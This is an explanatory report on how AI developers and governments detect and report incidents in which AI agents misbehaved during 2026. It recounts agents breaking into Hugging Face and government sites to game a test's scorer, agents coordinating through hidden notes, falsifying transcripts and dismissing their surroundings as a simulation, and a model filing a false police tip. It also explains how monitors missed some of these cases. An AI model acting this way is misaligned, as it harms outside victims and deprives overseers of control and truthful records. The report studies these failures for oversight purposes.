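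Each training or test run produces a transcript of the model's actions and usually its "chain of thought", the working notes it writes before acting. Developers can also read much of what their customers type and can close an account.

Because the developer has the model itself, it can also rerun an event, which an investigator with only the transcript cannot do. Anthropic did this after a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet, while writing in its notes that the internet was a simulation. Researchers restarted the model at different points in the transcript with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and found that this made little difference to its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

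Developers try to detect warning signs in their systems' activity in several steps. Software saves the transcripts, and a filter that needs little computing power picks out those with a suspicious feature, such as an outside web address. A language model then checks these for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around restrictions. A staff member reviews the worst cases and decides whether to stop the activity.

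Anthropic used a version of this method in 2026 to search about 481 million old transcripts for break-ins. The filter selected 9.2 million of them. Among these, the second stage found seven relevant transcripts, or about one in every 1.3 million. They came from four incidents that staff already knew about, and the search found nothing else as serious. Reading all the selected transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken a person more than 750 working years, so developers have little choice but to use AI models for this monitoring.

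The watching model can also make mistakes. Some new monitors that Anthropic tried on the old incidents missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted that model's repeated statements that nothing around it was real. A separate set of monitors, which can block an action while the model is still working, reliably caught this behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are models that carry out a task step by step with tools such as a command line or a web browser. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet.

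In May 2026 some AI agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw examples of both around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the notes, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

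On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the shared service, and the next day investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. These episodes were close to what safety engineers call near misses, events that cause no harm but foreseeably could have.

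A new message board appeared on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained passwords and some internal data. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to help them trick the software that scored the test.

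Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated further and asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

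The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair. An OpenAI team saw the first signs more than six weeks before the attack. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and the administrator takeover was discovered six days before it. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning might have helped, but until then it had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on training and testing.

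### The other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Staff began on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had found three cases among 141,006 runs in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, the model obtained a database with several hundred rows of real data.

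In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

OpenAI's models had also broken into Australian government sites, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* mentions. One target was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

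In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases, which it found by extending its search to tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When it could not load the copy, it used the real website instead. A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications and the department had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

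In another test, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

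| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the victim or government was told | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026, after unauthorised traffic from May | Early signs in May; traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July; Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July | Stopped the test, shut down the main model, extended monitoring |
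| OpenAI models at the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | Had already restricted agents' internet access after the July attack |
| Anthropic models at real organisations | January 2026 (one case); the earliest of the other three in April | 24 July for three cases; August for the January one | From 27 July for the first three; later for the fourth | Stopped cybersecurity tests, searched more transcripts, agreed to a METR investigation |
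| Anthropic's 20 visa applications | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | Cut live internet access for all internal tests |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | Stopped the test process; same internet cut |

The year of the 19 visa applications is uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives August 2025, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives August 2026, after the single application in May. Depending on which date is right, Anthropic took about 13 months to notice them or only one or two.

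### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected its own intruder, which was unusual among the victims. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A spam filter stopped the false tip before detectives saw it, but a filter can discard a message without anyone checking who wrote it. In the Mythos 5 case, the public package repository that hosted the malicious package automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, and Anthropic did not find out until it searched its transcripts.

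Outsiders can sometimes see a developer's agents at work. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that presumably belonged to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. But most victims will see no more than an odd login or a strange form. If the developer doesn't check what its agents did, there may be nobody else who can trace such events to them.

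Most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". It told the victims of the first three break-ins it found about three days after discovering them, but the earliest was by then around three months old. OpenAI took longer to report the Medicare incident, telling the Australian government at least ten days, and possibly as many as 40, after learning of the access.

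Searching old transcripts helps a developer repair a leak and warn the victims. But if one of these agents had done something irreversible, a review three months later would have come too late to prevent it. A developer that wants to find out in time to intervene has to read transcripts while the agents are still running.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June arrived in time, and the people who received it correctly traced the activity to the test, but they then let the test continue. More alerts would not have corrected that decision, though a different rule about what to do when in doubt might have. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Its new system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying in an agent's reasoning or actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

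This is a good rule, since a false alarm usually does no more than interrupt an experiment. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that claim already knowing what the system had to find, and checking the claim was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

Live monitoring also depends on accurate transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were minor, but developers cannot assume that future ones will be minor too.

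### When the warning concerns a user

In all these cases, a model did something nobody had asked for. A developer may also learn that a person is dangerous, and then holds the kind of evidence a security service normally looks for.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human reviewers identified conversations about violence. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet the company's standard at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

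OpenAI has since loosened its reporting standard and says it would have reported the account under the new one. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns that they later returned. Officers knew of the danger and did not prevent the attack, but the conversations might have changed how they judged that danger.

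Supporters of a legal duty to report can point out that a ban protects only the company's own service. The second account shows that a ban does little to restrain a determined user, and a company has no power to search a house or take away a gun. Supporters can also cite a precedent from medicine, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

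A therapist, however, knows the patient, while a company relies mostly on software that scans the messages of hundreds of millions of strangers, many of whom are writing fiction, joking or venting. Suppose that a company bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that 20 of their owners will later attack someone. If it reported them all, one report in 1,000 would concern a future attacker. At four hours per report, the police would need about 40 full-time officers, which many countries could afford. The greater harm would be to the other 19,980 people, some of them mentally ill teenagers for whom a police visit could end badly. Other users would stop confiding in a chatbot, and the company would then no longer see their warning signs.

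A broad duty would also encourage companies to report almost everything to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a strict requirement of imminence would exclude early evidence, which is the most useful for prevention because there is still time to check it. The ban, for example, came about eight months before the shooting. It would make more sense to ask how specific and serious the threat is, and to let trained people decide whether a nurse, a social worker or a police officer should follow it up.

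Companies may need outside tips even about people who work with their models. In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a few contractors who were using models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was available to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

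### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that finds a problem in its own model has several reasons to play it down, the plainest being money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic's agreements for computing power could cost up to $517 billion. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with such commitments will find it hard to halt its work for long over an ambiguous transcript from its model, particularly if its rivals carry on.

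Legal risk gives companies another reason to leave details out of incident reports. A useful report has to explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its report that its staff saw the activity on 27 June and let the test continue. This is one of the most instructive sentences in the report, but a cautious lawyer would probably have wanted to remove it.

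Disclosure to a government can carry political risks too. Anthropic warns in its share-listing documents that its public positions on AI policy could expose it to investigations, licensing restrictions or visa measures against its employees, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The warning concerns the company's lobbying, not its incident reports, but a company that expects hostile treatment may hesitate to volunteer bad news. After the October disclosures, the White House demanded immediate notice of such incidents and said it would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalty.

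Developers also decide what outsiders may examine. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 transcripts. OpenAI set the period and the questions, could remove non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own response, so METR could not assess why staff had let the test continue in June. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report indicates it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to models for its experiments.

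METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this worry affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. The worry was reasonable, but an investigator who depends on future invitations is not fully independent. In September OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside their companies, which would widen access but might not end that dependence.

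Congress has had less success. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained that the company had not released the logs he requested or fully answered most of his questions. One question was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. That number would be more informative than any single incident because it would give some idea of how often the controls fail.

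Without such figures, comparing companies by their published incidents is misleading. Anthropic has disclosed a great deal partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. A competitor that never searched would have nothing to report and might look safer. Any penalty based on the number of disclosed incidents would therefore reward companies for not searching.

### What speaks for the developers

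The same record contains good reasons to keep developers at the centre of monitoring. They acted quickly once they understood what they had found. OpenAI went public one day after tracing the attack, and by the fifth day it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Anthropic found three break-ins in a collection of transcripts in one day, whereas an outside agency would have needed much longer just to obtain the transcripts.

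Disclosure also spread knowledge between companies. Anthropic might not have found its break-ins that summer if OpenAI had kept silent about Hugging Face, and Anthropic in turn used its report to urge other laboratories to run similar searches.

Anthropic also corrected itself publicly. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After more experiments, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in a simulated version of its test, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour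 this serious.

A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would not have published most of this. But both companies chose to be candid about incidents that did little lasting damage. They might be less candid about an incident that threatened the company's survival, and outsiders would have no way to know.

### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues trace the problem to how companies make decisions. They think people give up control of AI gradually, by delegating one thing after another until nobody is in a position to say no. They propose that each consequential decision should be owned by a named individual, rather than a committee or department, who can later explain why they made it.

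The company would write a record before acting on the decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Someone would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. If the owner had overridden a warning, the summary would name the owner. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. The paper compares this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory.

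Under this scheme, someone would have been responsible for OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the test continue, and would have recorded the reason. Writing it down might have led somebody to ask why isolated agents were exchanging notes. The record would also have been available to the leaders who, a week later, still did not understand that agents were communicating. But whoever is on duty at night makes many of these decisions, and requiring a form before each one could delay an emergency stop. It makes more sense to require the form before decisions to continue, and to let anyone on duty stop first and write the reason afterwards.

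Companies could misuse the names by blaming one employee for the failure of a whole organisation. To prevent this, the paper proposes that reviewers judge the decision rather than its result. They would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence and replied to the warning in writing, so an owner could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If reviewers looked only at results, owners would avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The paper also concedes that a record which can change nothing is useless, and it leaves binding contracts and laws for a later stage.

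For now they ask companies only to publish who holds each power, since when, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. "We have not yet stopped anything" would be an acceptable answer. In its plan after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI partly meets this request by promising to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and notify victims. The plan mentions identifying the teams that must take part but names no individuals.

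## Government regulators and AI safety institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to publish about the 2026 break-ins and when. Governments can take part of that decision away from developers by requiring them to report incidents to a public authority. They can also test models themselves, which makes them less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. Few governments have made much progress on either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

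### Following a report through California's system

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. Suppose that on 1 March such a company discovers that a model its staff use internally has been deleting entries from its own activity logs to keep monitoring software from detecting that it was copying files to an outside server.

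The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

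An analysis for the California Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the law also counts serious injuries. The model that deletes its logs would come under the fourth heading if the company accepts that the risk of such a catastrophe has materially risen, which only the company can judge for now.

If the company accepts this, it has 15 days from the discovery, until 16 March, to notify the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. According to the law as published on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the reporting form includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form need not include the cause, the logs or the repairs. The company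 may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours, and the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

OES must review the report. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, OES or the state's Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. The law requires nothing further of OES, not even an investigation or a reply, and gives it no power to stop the model. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

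Large developers must also send OES confidential summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries may matter more than the incident reports, because OpenAI had never released the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The California Office of Emergency Services (OES) has to publish its first count of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until this anonymised, aggregated count appears, the public has no right to know how many reports OES has received or whether any led to action, though a company or an official could volunteer the information.

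The number of incidents OES reports can be roughly compared with a count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. By his own tally, the true number is probably above 80, but Mitiga sells protection against such incidents, so the higher figure needs independent confirmation. Even if OES reports far fewer than 30, that will not prove that companies broke the law.

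### Incidents below the threshold

Developers would probably not have had to report most of the incidents of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. The agents did falsify small parts of their transcripts, but a lawyer could argue that this did not show a materially higher risk of 50 deaths. Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip are even further from the threshold. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, makes the duty sound broader than it is by giving "loss of control" as an example of a reportable incident, when loss of control alone is not enough.

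The deadline is also more lenient than it looks, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. If the false tip had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic could have reported it to OES on the day it told the police and still met the deadline, 81 days after the model sent the tip. A law could require companies to search old transcripts regularly, though it can't make them notice an incident by a certain date.

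The law's design explains some of this leniency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an arrangement in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The purpose is to collect evidence for later laws without fixing rules that may soon be out of date. The guide acknowledges that California will have to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. At present, the arrangements for developers to set their own practices and disclose evidence are much further along than those for checking their claims.

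### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have had a good chance of qualifying. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, so New York will require faster reporting than California but won't cover many more incidents.

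According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the act also set up an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang argue that a law which selects models by training cost and computing power will miss many dangerous agents. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want the companies that build or deploy agents based on such models to report incidents too.

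In the European Union the threshold for harm is much lower. A single death counts as a "serious incident" under the AI Act, as does serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An American company that sells its models in Europe could therefore have to tell the AI Office about an incident that it does not have to report to California.

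| Arrangement | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury after loss of control or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
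| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | State office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; severe disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
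| US federal guidance | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls; near misses | Voluntary | A NIST centre and the NSA | None |

Even two days is too slow to stop an incident in progress. Participants at a federal workshop warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In most cases a report can only help prevent the next incident, so its value depends on how well it explains the cause. California requires very little explanation of the cause.

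### What counts as a control incident

The federal guidance recommends much more, but it is voluntary. Three agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued it on 16 October 2026 under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards, and CISA is the federal agency for defending computer systems. President Trump has ordered officials to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

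The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cyberattack. Hoefer points out that an incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company has suffered. He thinks the visa applications look a lot like one.

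"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If somebody hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed under the guidance. The distinction helps investigators because a model that obeys a stranger needs a different fix from one that oversteps by itself. The Mitiga executive objects that the distinction does not account for victims, who suffer the same damage either way.

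A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By these definitions, OpenAI probably had a control incident in May, when its agents began reaching the internet without permission. If it had followed the guidance then, it would have shut down the agents involved, paused similar ones and checked that its fixes worked before resuming, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

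National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists specific practices, including keeping logs that agents cannot alter and replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. When an incident happens during training, the developer should also avoid a repair that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect, because a model that is penalised whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving.

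After filing any reports the law requires, companies should voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA. They should also notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised. This addresses part of the Mitiga executive's complaint, though the guidance is still written mainly for those who train and test models and gives less help to affected organisations.

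The National Law Review article predicts that courts will use the guidance as a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A company that ignored it might then find it harder to defend against a negligence claim. The guidance could therefore gain some legal force without a vote in Congress, but only after someone has been harmed and sued.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Whether reporting becomes compulsory at the federal level depends partly on the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces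 formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force then had 120 days to answer questions about the government's role, so its findings are due around 12 February 2027. The charter reportedly asks it to examine whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. The findings must also cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times.

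Michael is responsible for building the reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The system would thus cover more than the October guidance, which is mainly about models that overstep by themselves. At its first meeting, the Force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

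It has so far demanded more than it has the power to enforce. In October it demanded immediate notice of incidents, calling this a national security duty and no longer voluntary, but nobody had explained how the government would monitor compliance, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord and set dates for internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

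Kupor points to existing civil and criminal law for enforcement. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety* reports that legal experts expect difficulties, because hacking and product liability laws were not written with AI models in mind. American hacking law, for instance, generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer. If a model breaks in without instructions, a prosecutor would struggle to identify anyone who intended it.

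Congress may act without waiting for the Force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

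### Governments that run their own tests

A government laboratory can test models itself instead of relying on company reports, which contain only what the company has noticed and is willing to write down. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which created false identities, contacted real people and tried to insert malicious code into a widely used open-source software project. The institute called it the most serious case of AI deception documented so far, according to the TRT Haber news report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* (in Turkish).

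This is a good argument for public testing, since Anthropic's own pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe. It also shows that testers can cause incidents, because the model contacted people who were not part of any experiment. A government laboratory therefore needs the same containment as a company. The American guidance is addressed to those who evaluate highly capable agents as well as those who train them.

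A small institute cannot reliably find rare behaviour just by repeating tests. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 3 per cent, because a model that misbehaves at that rate would still pass all 100 about one time in 20. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 runs. At that rate, an institute running 500 tests of the same kind would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a break-in.

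Testers get around this by choosing situations in which they expect trouble. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one break-in, Mythos 5 misbehaved so often that two runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing the problem. But testers have to think of the right situation beforehand, which is difficult. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Matias and Zhang argue that rewarding models during training gives them an incentive to mislead testers, and that scientists lack a reliable way to minimise this.

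The American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It may test models, write voluntary standards and publish its findings. It cannot force a developer to hand over an unreleased model or delay a release, so it works through agreements with developers. It signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The British institute also depends on developers' consent for early access.

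Voluntary testing has worked well where the tester and the developer wanted the same result. In 2025 the American centre found a way to take control of computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Developers have good reason to welcome such discoveries, because criminals could otherwise make them first. They might be less willing to accept evidence that their most profitable model should not be on sale.

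The centre needs no permission to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence of American superiority and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. The measurements may still be accurate, but a government that promotes its national industry has an interest in which models its laboratory examines.

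### Who directs the monitors

The centre's name changes show how close it is to politics. Lutnick dropped the word "safety" in 2025 with a statement against regulation, and the latest name follows Trump's order on terminology. An administration can also change the centre's priorities, budget or leadership.

For most of a century, Congress protected some federal regulators from this kind of pressure by letting the president dismiss their heads only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld such protection for FTC members in 1935, after President Roosevelt dismissed one for disagreeing with his policies. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC member, without claiming any misconduct. He won the resulting case, Trump v. Slaughter, in June 2026.

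The ruling makes it doubtful that Congress could create an AI regulator whose leaders would be protected from dismissal after an unwelcome warning, at least if the regulator could make rules or bring cases. The same problem affects older agencies that monitor catastrophic risks. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a public reason.

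Supporters of the ruling argue that a regulator the president cannot dismiss does not answer to the voters either. This is a fair point, since such a regulator could be as wrong or lazy as any other official and would be harder to replace. But the power to dismiss officials makes them answerable to one person, who may have staked his reputation on the technology they are watching. Kupor has argued against broadly slowing AI development because rival countries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. An official who concluded that a pause was necessary would have to persuade a White House that has already rejected the idea.

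States offer some protection because the president cannot dismiss their officials. California's governor can replace the head of the Office of Emergency Services (OES), but voters elect the Attorney General separately. The federal government can still challenge state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of an expert group on AI agents commented on the October guidance before publication. The group is part of a consortium that NIST runs with companies and other organisations. The members' comments probably improved the guidance, because few people outside the developers have had to shut down hundreds of agents at once. This also means that companies help set the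 standard by which courts may later judge them.

People take some of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Trust but Verify* records several moves in its author list, made around the time of the work. Michael Chen went from Oxford to OES, the agency that receives the reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped to lead the state-commissioned study behind SB 53, went from Carnegie to Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers and a former White House official, went to OpenAI. Kupor came to government as a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

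None of these moves is evidence of misconduct, and Singer and colleagues are unusually open in listing theirs. OES would do its job worse if it hired only people who had never studied AI. But officials who hope to work for a developer soon may hesitate to offend it. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have supervised would reduce that temptation, but it would also make public jobs less attractive to specialists who can earn far more elsewhere. Publishing test methods and results has fewer drawbacks, and it helps because outsiders can then check the work regardless of who did it.

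Kupor says the government will not just wait for companies to report that they have done their work. He has suggested that officials could check the findings of outside auditors, which would require the government to have enough experts to recognise a poor audit.

### Why companies under-report, and whether to protect them

A company that discovers an incident has to weigh the cost of reporting it against the chance that someone else will reveal it. Suppose that reporting would lead to $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and that an unreported incident has a 10 per cent chance of coming out anyway. If it does come out, the company loses the same $50 million and also pays California's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore $5.1 million, about a tenth of the cost of reporting.

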